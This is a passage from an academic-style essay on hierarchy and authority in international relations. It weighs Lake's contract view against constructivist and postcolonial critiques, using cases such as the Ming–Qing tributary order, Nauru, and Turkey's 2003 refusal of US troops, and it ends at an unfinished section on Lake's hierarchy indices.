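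This fits the network account but isn't a clean test of it, because President Jimmy Carter's administration had also cut military aid to the regime. A more general weakness of the account is that one can nearly always find broken ties after a government falls. Predicting a fall would require mapping the ties beforehand and identifying which ones the regime could not survive losing.

### Whose acceptance counts

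In December 1947, Panama's government signed an agreement to let the United States keep wartime bases outside the Canal Zone. Large protests followed. Within two weeks the National Assembly unanimously rejected the agreement, and the United States left the bases. If foreign troops had stood between the assembly and the protesters, the agreement might well have survived, and a historian who had only the text would have concluded that Panama consented.

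A signature is the easiest sign that a state has made the trade Lake described in 2007, but it is a very low standard. Díaz's government also signed, so any client government's agreement would count as the nation's consent.

A hierarchy's survival depends a good deal on acceptance by the people who keep the subordinate state's government in power. If these people think the dominant state is entitled to their obedience, it has authority over them, but their belief doesn't give it authority over the rest of the population.

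Lake's definition of authority requires broad acceptance among citizens. This is the right standard for the claim that one country has authority over another, but it is also the hardest to check. Formal votes aren't always reliable evidence of acceptance. After Egypt's 1979 referendum on the US-brokered peace treaty with Israel, the government reported that 99.9 percent had voted yes, a result that is weak evidence of what Egyptians thought.

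A contract theorist can reply that every nation negotiates through agents whom some of its citizens opposed. This is a fair defense of Adenauer, but it works less well for Díaz. The United States was helping to keep him in office, so his agreement to its terms is poor evidence that his country accepted them.

Another reply, which I find stronger, is that the losers in a policy dispute may still gain from the hierarchy as a whole.

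Lake made this point in *Legitimating Power* (2013), which considers both the size of the gains from hierarchy and how close a society's preferences are to those of the United States. In the example above, the opposition lost 30 points. If American protection were also worth 40 points to every citizen, the opposition would gain 10 overall and could reasonably accept the deal. That is plausible for West Germans who disliked Adenauer but feared the Soviet Union, and much less so for Nicaraguans in 1912. Whether the contract view is right about a country therefore depends on whether most of its people value the protection more than the policies they lose.

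### Telling a national bargain from a factional one

A free change of government is probably the best test of whether a bargain serves the nation or a faction. An opposition that wins power should keep a bargain that serves the nation and try to end one that serves a faction. West Germany's Social Democrats had fought rearmament within the Western alliance, but they accepted NATO membership in 1960, and Willy Brandt kept the country in NATO after he became chancellor in 1969.

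Nicaragua shows how the test can mislead. In 1927 the Liberal leader José María Moncada agreed with the American envoy to disarm his troops in return for an election under American supervision. The Liberals won that election in 1928, and Moncada, now president, wanted the marines to stay. The United States had found a second partner, while Augusto Sandino, a Liberal general who rejected the deal, fought the marines until they left. The test works only if the incoming party really opposed the arrangement and could have ended it without being punished.

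How long a government lasts after its protector leaves also helps show how much support it has at home. U.S. marines left Nicaragua's capital in August 1925, and by the end of October a coup had begun that soon drove the president from office. A government with broad support should last longer than that unless a foreign army attacks it.

What the dominant state's support pays for also matters. Air defenses protect everyone, including the opposition, while riot police and payments to a president's relatives mostly help the faction in power. Lake's model separates money for suppression from side payments, and a researcher could sort real aid budgets similarly. The sorting would be imprecise because a government can use a battalion to guard a border and later use the same battalion to break a strike.

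A dominant state that relies on a faction should be wary of free elections because its allies might lose, while one that has a bargain with most of the nation has little to fear from them. Surveys can also show whether acceptance of the dominant state's authority crosses party lines or is limited to the ruling coalition's supporters.

Even broad acceptance does not explain how the allied group became so large. In West Germany, the occupying powers decided after the war which parties and newspapers could operate, which gave them some influence over voters' later choices. Zürn argues that Lake's approach, by focusing on actors and their preferences, downplays where those preferences came from.

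## Constructivist and postcolonial objections to the contract view

Constructivists have long shared Zürn's complaint about preferences. A bargain requires parties that exist and have preferences before they negotiate. Constructivists doubt that states in a hierarchy meet this condition, because the hierarchy itself may have made them what they are.

Panama is an extreme example. In November 1903, separatists declared independence from Colombia while American warships kept Colombia from sending reinforcements. Fifteen days later a French engineer, Philippe Bunau-Varilla, signed the canal treaty on the new country's behalf, just before Panama's own delegates reached Washington. The new government ratified it within weeks, partly because it feared that the United States would otherwise withdraw its protection. Panama owed its existence to the country that gained from the treaty, even if one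 can call the treaty an exchange of sovereignty for protection.

### How a hierarchy can shape its members

In *Hierarchies in World Politics*, Bially Mattern and Zarakol identify three "logics" in the scholarship, meaning three accounts of how hierarchy works:

- Under the logic of trade-offs, hierarchy is a bargain that actors accept because it solves a problem for them. Lake's contract belongs here.
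- Under the logic of positionality, each place in a hierarchy comes with a social role, and the role shapes behavior. A junior ally might get used to asking what its protector thinks before forming a view of its own.
- Under the logic of productivity, hierarchy helps create the actors themselves. Once officials start to sort countries into "developed" and "developing", for example, there are ministries, experts and loans for the second kind, and governments learn to describe their needs in those terms.

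Daase, Deitelhoff and Witt, in *The Elephant in the Room of International Relations*, describe the contrast with Lake in similar terms. On the structural view, states are "born into" a world that already assigns roles and determines who is a legitimate actor. They argue that the contract view puts so much weight on free choice and legitimacy that it can't cover every kind of rule between states. They also share MacDonald's worry that the structural view blurs hierarchy and inequality. If every inequality shapes what states want, no state is outside a hierarchy, and it becomes hard to say what hierarchy changes.

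Scholars also disagree about what authority consists of. In *Four Conceptions of Authority in International Relations*, a review essay in *International Organization*, Kustermans and Horemans (2021) find four answers. Authority as contract rests on an exchange. Authority as domination rests on unequal power that has come to seem natural to the people under it. Authority as impression comes from qualities in the ruler that inspire awe or respect. Authority as consecration comes from a tie between the ruler and something both sides hold sacred.

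Only authority as contract involves a bargain. Kustermans and Horemans argue that how subordinates experience authority affects how they respond to it, and therefore how stable the authority is. Someone who obeys out of awe and one who obeys after adding up the benefits may behave alike for years, but they will probably react differently when the benefits stop.

### The Chinese tributary order

Most cases in hierarchy theory involve the United States or a European power, but there is an older one in East Asia. Under the Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1911) dynasties, China's emperor claimed to rank above all other rulers. Neighboring kings sent envoys with gifts, called tribute, and dated their letters to him by the Chinese calendar. In return, he sent gifts, let their merchants trade, and confirmed new kings in a ceremony called investiture. Between missions, the kings mostly governed as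 they liked.

The political scientist David Kang argues in *Hierarchy and Legitimacy in International Systems* (2010) that cultural achievement mattered as much in this order as economic or military strength. In his account, Korea ranked above Japan because it had adopted more of China's Confucian institutions, although Japan was stronger. He also argues that the order was remarkably peaceful. He counts one war among China, Korea and Japan between 1368 and 1841, the Japanese invasion of Korea in 1592–1598. Including Vietnam adds one more, the Ming occupation of 1407–1428. Kang says he worked from historians' studies rather than original documents, and Hansen (2011) confirms this in *International Relations Discovers the Chinese Tribute System*, a welcoming review of his book.

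If Kang is right, shared ideas rather than a contract determined each state's rank. A Korean official who had studied the Chinese classics since childhood accepted that the emperor ranked higher without weighing the value of order against lost autonomy.

Hui (2023), in *‘Getting Asia right’*, objects to how Kang counts wars. Kang leaves out the Manchu invasions of Korea in 1627 and 1637 because he classes the Manchus as nomads, outside the Confucian world. Yet seven years after the second invasion, the Manchus took Beijing and began to rule China as the Qing dynasty, and scholars generally treat them as leaders of the Confucian world from then on. Kang also leaves the Qing intervention in Vietnam in 1788 off his list of major wars. Adding these three raises the total from two wars in 473 years to five, or from one every 237 years to one every 95.

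Five is still few compared with Europe in the same centuries, but shared culture need not be the reason. Hui cites other scholars who point to the distances between these countries and to China's far greater strength, which made attacking it foolish. China also had reason to leave Vietnam alone after failing to hold it in the 1420s.

Hui also finds much fear and resentment behind the ceremonies. In 1370, King Kongmin of Korea agreed to become a Ming tributary. When a Ming envoy came to install a stone marking Korea's lower rank, the king avoided receiving him and later threw the stone away. A later Korean dynasty formally adopted a policy of "serving the great" after hearing that the Ming had invaded Vietnam. Its king, T'aejong, told his officials to serve the Ming with integrity but also to strengthen fortifications and store supplies, and he complained of having to restrain his anger. Vietnam's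 rulers called themselves kings when they wrote to China and emperors when they addressed their own subjects.

The political scientist Ian Hurd separates fear, self-interest and legitimacy as reasons to comply, and T'aejong's remarks seem to express mostly fear. Chinese records would not have shown this motive, because they listed foreign missions as tribute missions, even the one that Britain sent in 1793 under Lord Macartney, who thought he was there to negotiate.

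Kings also had reasons at home to accept the emperor's rank. According to ChinaFile's *China's Hegemony*, a summary of a book by Ji-Young Lee, China's neighbors accepted or defied it depending on how their leaders sought legitimacy among their own people. The general who founded Korea's Choson dynasty in 1392 had seized power in a coup, so he had good reason to want an emperor's confirmation. His motive may have been cynical, but investiture could help him only if other Koreans cared what the emperor thought. Foreign authority could therefore make a king more secure at home, which fits Kustermans and Horemans's further point that international authority need not weaken a state's sovereignty and may strengthen it.

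However, people could care about Chinese civilization without accepting orders from China. Hui cites evidence that educated Japanese and Vietnamese revered the civilization while despising the Chinese state. They wrote in Chinese, but this need not mean they felt bound to obey China, since people all over the world now write in English without thinking they owe the United States obedience.

### Korea after the fall of the Ming

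The Manchu conquest of China in 1644 comes close to a test of whether culture or power held the order together. China remained strong under the new Qing dynasty but lost its cultural claim to lead, because Koreans regarded the Manchus as barbarians. If Korea had complied mainly out of respect for Confucian civilization, it should have stopped sending tribute. It continued for more than two centuries, even though educated Koreans denied that the Qing had any right to lead. The Manchus had already shown their power over Korea in 1637, when they took two Korean princes hostage, demanded troops and supplies for their own wars, and told Korea to stop building fortifications. Korea's behavior after 1644 is therefore roughly what a realist would predict.

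The same episode includes some of the best evidence that Korean deference to the Ming had been sincere. In 1704, sixty years after the Ming lost Beijing, the Korean king built an altar on his palace grounds to honor a Ming emperor. The Ming could no longer reward or punish anyone, and the Qing might have taken offense. Fear of a foreign power or hope of gain from one does not explain the altar well, though honoring the Ming may have raised the king's standing with his own officials.

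This emperor had sent armies to help Korea against the Japanese in the 1590s, and Koreans called the monument the Altar of Great Gratitude. A contract theorist could reasonably say they were honoring a protector who had met his obligations, but the rites there look more like consecration. One altar is too little evidence to tell whether his protection or the consecration mattered more, and the distinction may not have meant much to people who sacrificed to a dead emperor out of gratitude.

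The case also shows how easily observers can mistake rank for rule. Korea accepted that the emperor ranked above its kings, but for long periods he gave them few commands except about ceremony. Lake would count that as a shallow hierarchy, and much of Kang's evidence concerns status rather than obedience.

The political scientist Seo-Hyun Park, whom Hui quotes, gives a constructivist account that does not assume admiration for China. She argues that hierarchies last because everyone recognizes their constraints as a social fact, whether or not anyone consents. A Korean king could resent the emperor's rank and still know that his own officials and neighbors took it into account. Similarly, a shopkeeper who dislikes the central bank still accepts its banknotes because other people will accept them too.

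Whatever peace existed among Confucian states did not extend to other peoples. In the eighteenth century the Qing killed some 600,000 Zunghar Mongols in what is now Xinjiang. Hui objects that some modern scholars repeat the old distinction between civilized states and wild nomads by leaving such wars out of the record.

### The standard of civilization

European lawyers drew a similar line in the nineteenth century. According to an essay in the journal of HKW, a cultural center in Berlin, they held that international law applied only between "civilized" Western states. They judged most African and Asian peoples incapable of following European norms on trade, property and war. Those peoples therefore had no sovereign status, so they could not take part as equals in making the law.

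In practice, European governments often treated African rulers as competent to sign treaties. In the 1880s, agents of Britain, France and Germany collected hundreds of agreements in which rulers ceded land or accepted "protection". European governments could therefore recognise a ruler's standing to give up sovereignty without recognising a right to keep it. Some of these rulers could not read the agreements, and some had no authority over the land they were ceding.

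Anghie argues in *The Evolution of International Law* that such episodes were central to the law, not exceptions to it. He claims that lawyers worked out what sovereignty meant largely through colonial encounters, whereas the usual account is that European states developed it among themselves and later extended it to everyone else. He also argues that a "civilising mission", the project of governing and transforming non-European peoples, has always driven international law. If he is right, one cannot describe a colony as a state that traded away some of its sovereignty, because lawyers had defined sovereignty in a way that denied colonies any.

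John Hobson and J. C. Sharman (2005), in *The Enduring Place of Hierarchy in World Politics*, find that hierarchies have been common since 1648, sustained first by religious ideas and later by racial, socialist and democratic ones. As ideas and identities changed, some hierarchies lost their support. Racial hierarchy is the clearest example. In 1900 a European minister could say in public that Africans were unfit to govern themselves, and many listeners would have thought it obvious. In 1960 the UN General Assembly resolved that a lack of preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. No country voted against the resolution, though nine abstained, including Britain, France and the United States.

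A contract theorist or a realist would add that the Second World War had made colonies harder for Britain and France to afford. That is surely part of the explanation, but not all of it. Portugal, one of the poorest countries in Western Europe, fought to keep its African colonies until 1974. The United States was far richer and stronger in 1946, when it gave the Philippines independence, than it had been in 1900.

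In *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), the political theorist Adom Getachew argues that legal independence did not end hierarchy between states. She describes "unequal integration", in which a state joins international society with heavier duties and weaker rights than other members. Ethiopia, for example, joined the League of Nations in 1923 after promising to act against slavery. When Italy invaded in 1935, it cited slavery as proof that Ethiopia had never been fit for membership. Getachew studies leaders such as Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana and Eric Williams of Trinidad and Tobago, who concluded that new states would stay dependent unless the world around them changed too. They tried to build regional federations, and later governments campaigned at the United Nations for a New International Economic Order, a set of rules on trade and investment more favorable to poor countries. The federations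 collapsed, and rich countries mostly resisted the new rules.

### Nauru

Anghie's interest in the subject began with Nauru, a Pacific island of about eight square miles that consisted largely of phosphate, a raw material for fertilizer. Germany annexed Nauru in 1888, and Australian troops took it in 1914. In 1919 Britain, Australia and New Zealand agreed to mine the phosphate through a joint board and sell it to their own farmers at cost. The League of Nations settled the terms of their rule only after that agreement. It made Nauru a mandate, a territory whose rulers were supposed to treat the inhabitants' welfare as a "sacred trust of civilisation".

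Nauruans received small royalties. Protection was the other half of the supposed exchange, and it failed in 1942, when Japan occupied the island. Japan later deported about 1,200 Nauruans, and hundreds died. After the war mining resumed under United Nations trusteeship, and by independence in 1968 it had ruined about a third of the island. In 1964 Nauruans turned down an offer to resettle on an island off Queensland because Australia would not let them govern it as their own nation.

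Nauru wanted the three governments to restore the land mined before independence. In *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law*, Anghie recounts that they consistently denied the claim, and that in 1986 Nauru set up a commission of inquiry, for which he worked as a research assistant. Nauru then sued Australia at the International Court of Justice. Australia argued, among other things, that Nauruan leaders had given up the claim in 1967, when they agreed to buy the phosphate industry. In 1992 the court found that they had never clearly waived it and let the case go ahead. Australia settled the next year for 107 million Australian dollars.

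If Nauru's leaders had signed a clear waiver in 1967, they would have done so while negotiating independence with the governments that had mined the island. The mining had also reduced what Nauruans could live on if the talks failed. A waiver would have shown what the leaders were prepared to accept in that position, but it would have been little evidence of whether they thought those governments had a right to rule them.

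### Three charges against the contract view

Critics who raise cases like these often combine three charges that need different answers: the contract view is historically false, it excuses domination, and it explains too little.

The contract view is plainly false as a history of Nauru and most colonies, where foreign rule began with conquest or with treaties that one side barely understood. Lake has a fairly good reply, since he already excludes relations that rest on force alone. A sympathizer could add that most governments also began with conquest, and that authority depends on whether those ruled accept it now. William of Normandy took England by force in 1066, but few people in England today think the conquest deprives their government of the right to tax them.

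This reply defends the theory by narrowing it. If a relationship can start in conquest and become authority later, "contract" describes how people currently regard it and no longer explains how it arose. The charge also fits some cases better than others. Western European governments asked for American protection in 1949, and the contract view is a reasonable account of that case.

The charge that the contract view excuses domination looks weaker, at least as critics usually put it. The theory concerns only sociological legitimacy, and Lake calls some American hierarchies illegitimate.

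A better version of the charge is that Lake is willing to count acquiescence as a grant of authority. Researchers are much more likely to mistake fear for acceptance than acceptance for fear, so nearly all their mistakes about why people keep quiet favor the dominant state. A sympathizer can answer that this calls for better evidence rather than a different theory. That seems right, but scholars have often used the weaker evidence.

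Getachew raises a separate moral problem. The leaders she studies objected to domination, by which she means exposure to another's arbitrary power, even when nobody uses it. A people could accept a dominant state, do well under it and still be dominated in this sense. Lake's theory is consistent with this, but describing hierarchy as a bargain emphasizes what the weaker side receives rather than what the stronger side could do to it.

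The strongest of the three charges is that the contract view explains too little. A weak state compares the value of order, the loss of autonomy and its outside option, and the contract view takes all three as given. In Nauru, foreign governments had affected all three. They decided what protection to provide and who could speak for the island, and their mining made the alternatives worse. An analyst who started with the 1967 talks might predict the outcome quite well but still miss most of what had determined it.

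Lake can answer that every theory must take something as given, and that a simple one is useful if it predicts how subordinates behave. He can also fairly object that the alternatives are too flexible. Hui makes the same objection to scholars who use Confucianism to explain both China's wars and its peace, since a factor present in both cannot explain why one occurred instead of the other. And Bially Mattern and Zarakol treat the bargain as one logic among several, which makes the contract view incomplete rather than wrong.

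But simplicity does not help us interpret consent. When a relationship has shaped what the weaker side wants, that side's agreement is poor evidence that it is getting good value, or that it would have agreed without that influence. East Germany's leaders, for example, sincerely agreed with Moscow on many things. Better evidence has to come from outside the relationship, such as what people wanted before it began or still believe after it ends. The altar Korea built in 1704 to honor the Ming, decades after the dynasty fell, is more persuasive than anything a Korean court wrote to the Ming while the Ming could still send an army.

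## How to tell accepted authority from coercion

Most subordinate states leave no evidence as clear as that altar, so researchers have to judge from what a government did, what its officials said, and what happened when conditions changed.

### Three reasons to obey

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), Hurd describes three reasons an actor might obey a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that the rule is rightful and ought to be obeyed. He expects real cases to mix them.

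Hurd separates fear from interest by whether the weaker side ends up worse off than it was before, as it does under coercion. A state that obeys out of interest is taking the best option it has, even if someone else has narrowed the options. A neighbor that threatens to bomb a state's ports is using coercion, while one that offers to pay for a new port is appealing to interest. A threat to end a subsidy that the neighbor has paid for thirty years is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether the subsidy counts as part of the state's starting position.

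Believing that a rule is legitimate changes what an actor wants. Once the actor has internalized the rule, it obeys out of habit and deliberates only about disobeying. Most drivers, for example, stop at a red light without estimating the fine.

The three reasons lead to different behavior when conditions change.

| Reason for obeying | If the threat disappears | If the payoff disappears | Signs while both last |
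|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Obedience stops | Obedience continues | Heavy spending on surveillance and enforcement |
| Self-interest | Obedience continues | Obedience stops | Constant recalculation of costs and benefits |
| Belief that the rule is rightful | Obedience continues | Obedience continues | Little thought of disobeying |

The collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 is close to a case in which only the threat of Soviet force disappeared, because the Soviet Union could still have defended them against a foreign attack.

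The bottom row needs a qualification to fit Lake's theory. Relational authority rests on an exchange, so it should survive a single command that hurts the subordinate, but not a complete end to protection. If protection stops and obedience fades over five years, a contract theorist can say that authority gradually weakened, while a realist can say that the subordinate was slow to adjust. Neither theory specifies how long the fading should take.

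### Why compliance alone settles nothing

Suppose a dominant state tells three small states to keep a rival's warships out of their ports, and all three comply for twenty years. One fears invasion, one earns good money from the dominant state's naval base, and one thinks the order is proper. All three have a perfect compliance rate, despite their different reasons. Hurd asks what anyone could conclude from learning that states follow a rule 70 percent of the time, or 20, or 98.

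The realist inequality, with the term for duty added, shows how little an act of obedience reveals. A weak state complies when *b* + *ps* + *d* > *c*, so its compliance shows only that

*d* > *c* − *b* − *ps*.

If a researcher estimates that a state loses 35 by obeying, gains 20 and avoids an expected punishment of 10, duty must be worth more than 5 to explain why it obeys. But if each estimate could be wrong by 5 in either direction, that lower limit could be anywhere from −10 to 20, so the same act of obedience is consistent with a strong sense of duty or with none.

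Realists also face the difficulty of proving motives. Some of them treat coercion as the default explanation until someone proves another, but Hurd objects that a claim about fear is also a claim about motives and needs the same kind of proof.

Hurd's own method is to look at how governments make decisions. He applies it to the norm against taking other states' territory. If states respected borders only out of interest, their foreign ministries would constantly be working out whether an invasion would benefit them, but they hardly ever consider it. If only fear protected borders, weak states would keep disappearing. Canada could not stop an American invasion however much it spent on defense, yet its border has been secure. Hurd concludes that most states have internalized the norm.

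The method is much less reliable for hierarchies. American officials who never think of annexing Canada are ignoring something the United States could do, but Panamanian officials may never think of defying Washington because they consider it hopeless. Hurd acknowledges in a footnote that such silence is more interesting in strong states than in weak ones. What strong states take for granted can also change quickly, as it did in 2025, when President Donald Trump repeatedly proposed making Canada the fifty-first state.

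### Secret disobedience and costly obedience

Obedience that rests on fear should drop when nobody is watching. In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan both worked secretly toward nuclear weapons while they relied on American protection and knew that Washington opposed such programs. The United States found out and pressed them to stop. Taiwan later resumed its work and gave it up in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist defected to the United States. On nuclear weapons, at least, their compliance depended in large part on American surveillance rather than a sense of duty.

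Discovering cheating is good evidence against authority, but failing to find any is only weak evidence for authority. Cheating that fools the dominant state usually fools researchers too, at least until the archives open.

Another common idea is that a state shows it accepts an authority as legitimate when it obeys against its own interest. Hurd considers this incoherent, since a state that has internalized a rule has changed its view of its interests and sees no conflict. That is a fair point about the state's own view, but an outside observer can still measure the soldiers and money it commits when it obeys.

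In the Second World War, New Zealand made sacrifices to obey a weakened Britain. By February 1942 Japan had captured Singapore, and Britain could no longer protect its dominions in the Pacific. Australia brought two divisions home from the Middle East. New Zealand left its division there at Britain's request, and decided to do so again in 1943. Everyone in New Zealand knew that Singapore had fallen, so the case does not fit Gilpin's explanation that states go on deferring to a declining power because they have outdated information about its strength. Many New Zealanders felt a strong loyalty to Britain. But the United States had also offered to send troops to New Zealand if the division stayed where it was, so the government got a replacement for the protection it had lost. Duty fits this case better than most, but even here it is easy to find a self-interested motive.

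### Helping to punish others

How bystanders respond when a ruler punishes someone else can also help distinguish accepted authority from coercion. *Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority* (Dickson, Gordon and Huber 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants playing citizens chose how much to contribute to a common good. Another participant, the authority, could then pick one of them to punish. The remaining citizens could help or hinder the punishment, and the researchers used that choice to measure how people regarded the authority.

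Lake's idea of mutual legitimation relies on similar evidence, such as the Organization of American States' vote to isolate Cuba in 1964. But the governments that voted had more to fear than laboratory participants, since the United States was watching and might punish them next. Mexico was the only Latin American member to keep its embassy in Havana, and it suffered little for it. Refusal was thus possible for a large neighbor whose embassy in Cuba had some use for Washington, but Honduras could not count on the same tolerance. Support for punishment is therefore evidence of accepted authority mainly when bystanders can safely withhold it.

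### What an excuse concedes

Disobedience can also be informative. A government that breaks a rule but insists that it complied is at least acting as though the rule matters to someone. Hurd includes the study of such excuses among his methods, but warns that it is hard to tell whether a government believes in the rule or only claims to.

Daase and Deitelhoff (2019) argue in *Opposition and dissidence* that even legitimate rule meets resistance, so a refusal does not by itself disprove authority. They distinguish opposition, which accepts the existing order and expresses disagreement through its institutions, from dissidence, which rejects the order's rules and resists by unconventional means. An ally that says its parliament must first approve a deployment is in opposition, while one that denies that the dominant state may ask for troops at all is closer to dissidence.

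However, a frightened government would also make polite excuses. They carry little risk, so they are weak evidence of what a government believes. An open denial of the dominant state's rights is more informative because it invites punishment, and a government would seldom risk that for a view it did not hold or that its voters did not share.

### Whether a subordinate can leave

The political scientist Alexander Lanoszka finds coercion an unsatisfactory way to distinguish types of hegemon and turns to republican political theory. Like Getachew, this theory defines domination as exposure to arbitrary power, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Applied to states, the definition raises the questions of whether the subordinate can leave peacefully and whether anything checks the dominant state's power over it. A researcher can try to answer both without knowing what anyone feels.

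France and Hungary had very different experiences when they tried to leave. President Charles de Gaulle announced in March 1966 that France would leave NATO's military command. Some American officials were furious, but President Johnson decided not to fight the decision. Foreign troops left France by the 1967 deadline, and NATO moved its headquarters from Paris to Brussels. France stayed in the alliance and rejoined the command in 2009.

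An uprising began in Hungary on October 23, 1956, and Imre Nagy, a reforming communist, became prime minister. On November 1 he announced that Hungary was leaving the Warsaw Pact. Three days later Soviet forces attacked Budapest. About 2,500 Hungarians died in the fighting and some 200,000 fled abroad, and in 1958 the new government hanged Nagy.

Both alliance treaties committed their members for twenty years. France did not break that commitment, because it left the command and not the treaty.

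France and Hungary are not closely comparable, because Hungary was trying to leave completely and was ending one-party rule, whereas France wanted to stay an ally on looser terms. Soviet leaders also decided on October 31 to invade, the day before Nagy announced that Hungary was leaving the pact, so they were not simply punishing it for leaving. Romania may be a closer match for France. It persuaded Moscow to withdraw its troops in 1958 and refused to join the invasion of Czechoslovakia ten years later, while its Communist Party stayed firmly in control. Albania left the pact in 1968, and the Soviet Union did not invade. The United States accepted France's partial exit but spent decades punishing Cuba for a much more complete one. A dominant state can therefore allow exit in one relationship and deny it in another.

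If a subordinate can leave easily, fear is a poor explanation of why it stays, but it may stay out of either interest or belief. Difficulty leaving doesn't prove coercion either, since many people who could not easily leave their own country accept its government's authority. Lanoszka's questions are therefore a better measure of domination than of authority.

### Turkey's refusal in 2003

Turkey's refusal to let American troops through in 2003 can be explained in many ways. The United States wanted to send 62,000 troops through the country to invade Iraq from the north. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* (2003), the United States offered a $6 billion aid package, part of which could have supported $24 billion in loan guarantees. The Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 for the deployment on March 1, with 19 abstentions, but the motion failed by three votes because it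 needed a majority of the 533 members present.

Turkey had self-interested reasons to refuse, such as the fear that a war would bring an independent Kurdish state on its border and a flood of refugees. Yalçın (2013), in *Making Sense of 1 March*, argues that the government wanted to protect its autonomy from the instability that a war would cause. In his account, it practiced avoidance, which included bargaining over the smallest details to delay an agreement. But self-interest could also have explained a vote to pass the motion. General Hilmi Özkök, the chief of staff, said after the vote that Turkey could not prevent the war and would suffer the same damage either way, but that by helping it could at least get compensation and a shorter war.

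Some scholars describe Turkey's refusal as "soft balancing", in which states too weak to oppose a superpower militarily obstruct it diplomatically. Yalçın replies that Turkey's concerns were regional and that it was not trying to limit American power. In *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) compared soft balancing with four other explanations for opposition to the war in general, not just Turkey's, and found no evidence of soft balancing.

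Turkey's president, Ahmet Necdet Sezer, said that the constitution allowed foreign troops into the country only with "international legitimacy", which would require a new United Nations resolution. In his view, the Security Council had the right to authorize the war. He may have recognized no American authority, or he may have thought this particular command fell outside it.

The result may also have been partly an accident. The governing party was new to power, its leaders let members vote freely, and the army did not publicly back the motion beforehand. Yalçın doubts that inexperience or the party's Islamist roots explain much, since the previous government and the secular institutions had similar misgivings. Still, if three members who abstained or voted no had voted yes, Turkey would have been counted as an obedient ally, even though its people and officials would have held the same beliefs.

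The leaders' statements are somewhat more helpful. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, head of the governing party, defended the deployment as being in the national interest, and Özkök also argued from costs and benefits. Neither appealed to a duty to the United States, which suggests that such a duty carried little weight, though the argument would also have been very unpopular in a country so opposed to the war. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, reported that Erdoğan and Prime Minister Abdullah Gül afterward called the vote fully democratic and asked others to respect it. Gül insisted, in Deutsche Welle's *Turkish Parliament Refuses to Allow U.S. Troops In*, that relations with the United States were safe. In Daase and Deitelhoff's terms this was opposition, but Turkey could still hold a second vote and receive the money, so the two men also had practical reasons to be polite.

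The American response is also ambiguous. The United States withdrew its offer and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, began urging Turkey to keep its soldiers out of northern Iraq, which the earlier deal would have let them enter. By Hurd's standard, withdrawing an offer for something Turkey had not delivered was not coercion, because it left Turkey where it had started. Turkey opened its airspace on March 21, and Congress approved a smaller aid package of $1 billion. Taşpınar (2003), in *The Turkish Turnaround*, recalls that people summed up American policy after the war as "Forgive Russia, ignore Germany and punish France", which left Turks unsure what the policy toward Turkey was. If they could not tell months later what the consequences of refusal would be, scholars can hardly assume that parliament knew in advance.

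### What the audience expects

All these tests treat belief as fixed, for a researcher to detect. In *Legitimate governance in international politics*, Minatti (2024) sees it as something that rulers and audiences keep working out between them. Using the political theorist David Beetham's categories, he suggests comparing what each side expects about four things: the rules that bind a ruler, the source of those rules' authority, the common good that rule should serve, and how the ruled should express consent. The two sides compare their expectations through speeches, protests and everyday dealings, and sometimes change them. Minatti calls this "congruence-finding" and argues that a closer match brings more support and more stable rule.

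This is a problem for Lake, who assumes from the outset that a dominant state earns its authority by providing order. Minatti cites research on Afghanistan suggesting that rural communities did not mainly look to the state for services, because local and regional authorities had long provided most of them. A foreign-backed government could therefore provide useful services without gaining any right to rule. The United States justified its role there by popular sovereignty, and the Taliban by religious obedience. Minatti thinks both ideas were partly foreign to rural Afghans, but that the Taliban came closer to what they expected and were willing to negotiate some policies with them.

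The approach would have been useful in Turkey. In February, before the vote, Sezer demanded a United Nations resolution. His demand concerned the rules that should govern a war, and the American offer of money and trade did not address it. A researcher who had compared the demand with the offer could have predicted trouble, though not the result.

If a researcher infers a close match with the audience's expectations from a relationship's stability, using that match to explain the stability is circular, so someone has to record the expectations first. In Minatti's account, a ruler can also change what its audience expects, so even a good match does not answer the constructivists' question of where those expectations came from.

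### Which tests are usable

Researchers who study authority within a state have an easier task, because they can ask thousands of people what they believe and compare the answers with how they behave. Tyler (2015) reports that perceived legitimacy shapes compliance with the law and cooperation with the police at least as strongly as concern about punishment does. Surveys can also measure citizens' views of a foreign power, but decisions to obey one usually belong to a few officials, who have reasons to misstate their motives.

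The most useful cases are those in which a subordinate state could safely refuse a command and would immediately lose more than it gained by obeying, while the dominant state continued to protect it. A state moved only by fear or immediate gain would refuse. One that obeyed might have acted from duty or from a long-term interest in the protector's goodwill, and probably only private records made before the decision can show which. Officials who argued about how refusal would affect future aid were calculating, but the case for authority would be much stronger if they argued mostly about whether the dominant state was entitled to give the command.

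## Measuring security and economic hierarchy

The private records that could reveal a government's motives are mostly closed, and reading them for even one decision can take months. Comparing a hundred and fifty countries over fifty years therefore means relying on things outsiders can count. Lake introduced the best-known measures in 2007, in the article that set out the contract view. They cover American hierarchy from 1950 to 2000, with two indicators for security and two for economics.

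### Lake's four indicators

- Troops: the number of US troops in a country, divided by its population.
- Alliances: one divided by the number of the country's alliance partners that are not also allies of the United States. The country counts as its own partner, so this number is never below one. A country with no American alliance scores zero.
- Exchange rate: a four-step scale of how tightly the country ties its currency to the dollar. The steps are a floating rate, a crawling peg (which the government moves a little at a time), a fixed rate, and a merged currency. A country merges its currency by using the dollar itself or by backing its own money with dollars through a currency board.
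- Trade: the country's total trade with the United States as a share of its GDP, minus the same shares for China, France, Russia and Britain, the other permanent members of the UN Security Council. Negative results count as zero.

For a country with population *P*, GDP *Y* and *k* allies that are not allies of the United States, three of these are

troops = *T* / *P*

alliances = 1 / (1 + *k*), or 0 without an American alliance

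trade = max(0, (*M* − *R*) / *Y*)

where *T* is the number of American troops, *M* is trade with the United States and *R* is trade with the other four powers. The alliance and trade indicators are both rough measures of a country's outside options.

Troops per head and steps on a currency scale are in different units, so Lake divides each indicator by its highest value in 1995. He then adds the two security indicators, adds the two economic ones, and divides each sum by the highest sum of 1995. The top country on each index in 1995 therefore scores 1. Scores in other years can exceed 1 because they are divided by the same 1995 maximums. In *Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of online course notes that reanalyzes Lake's data, some security scores lie between 2 and 3.

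### An invented country's scores

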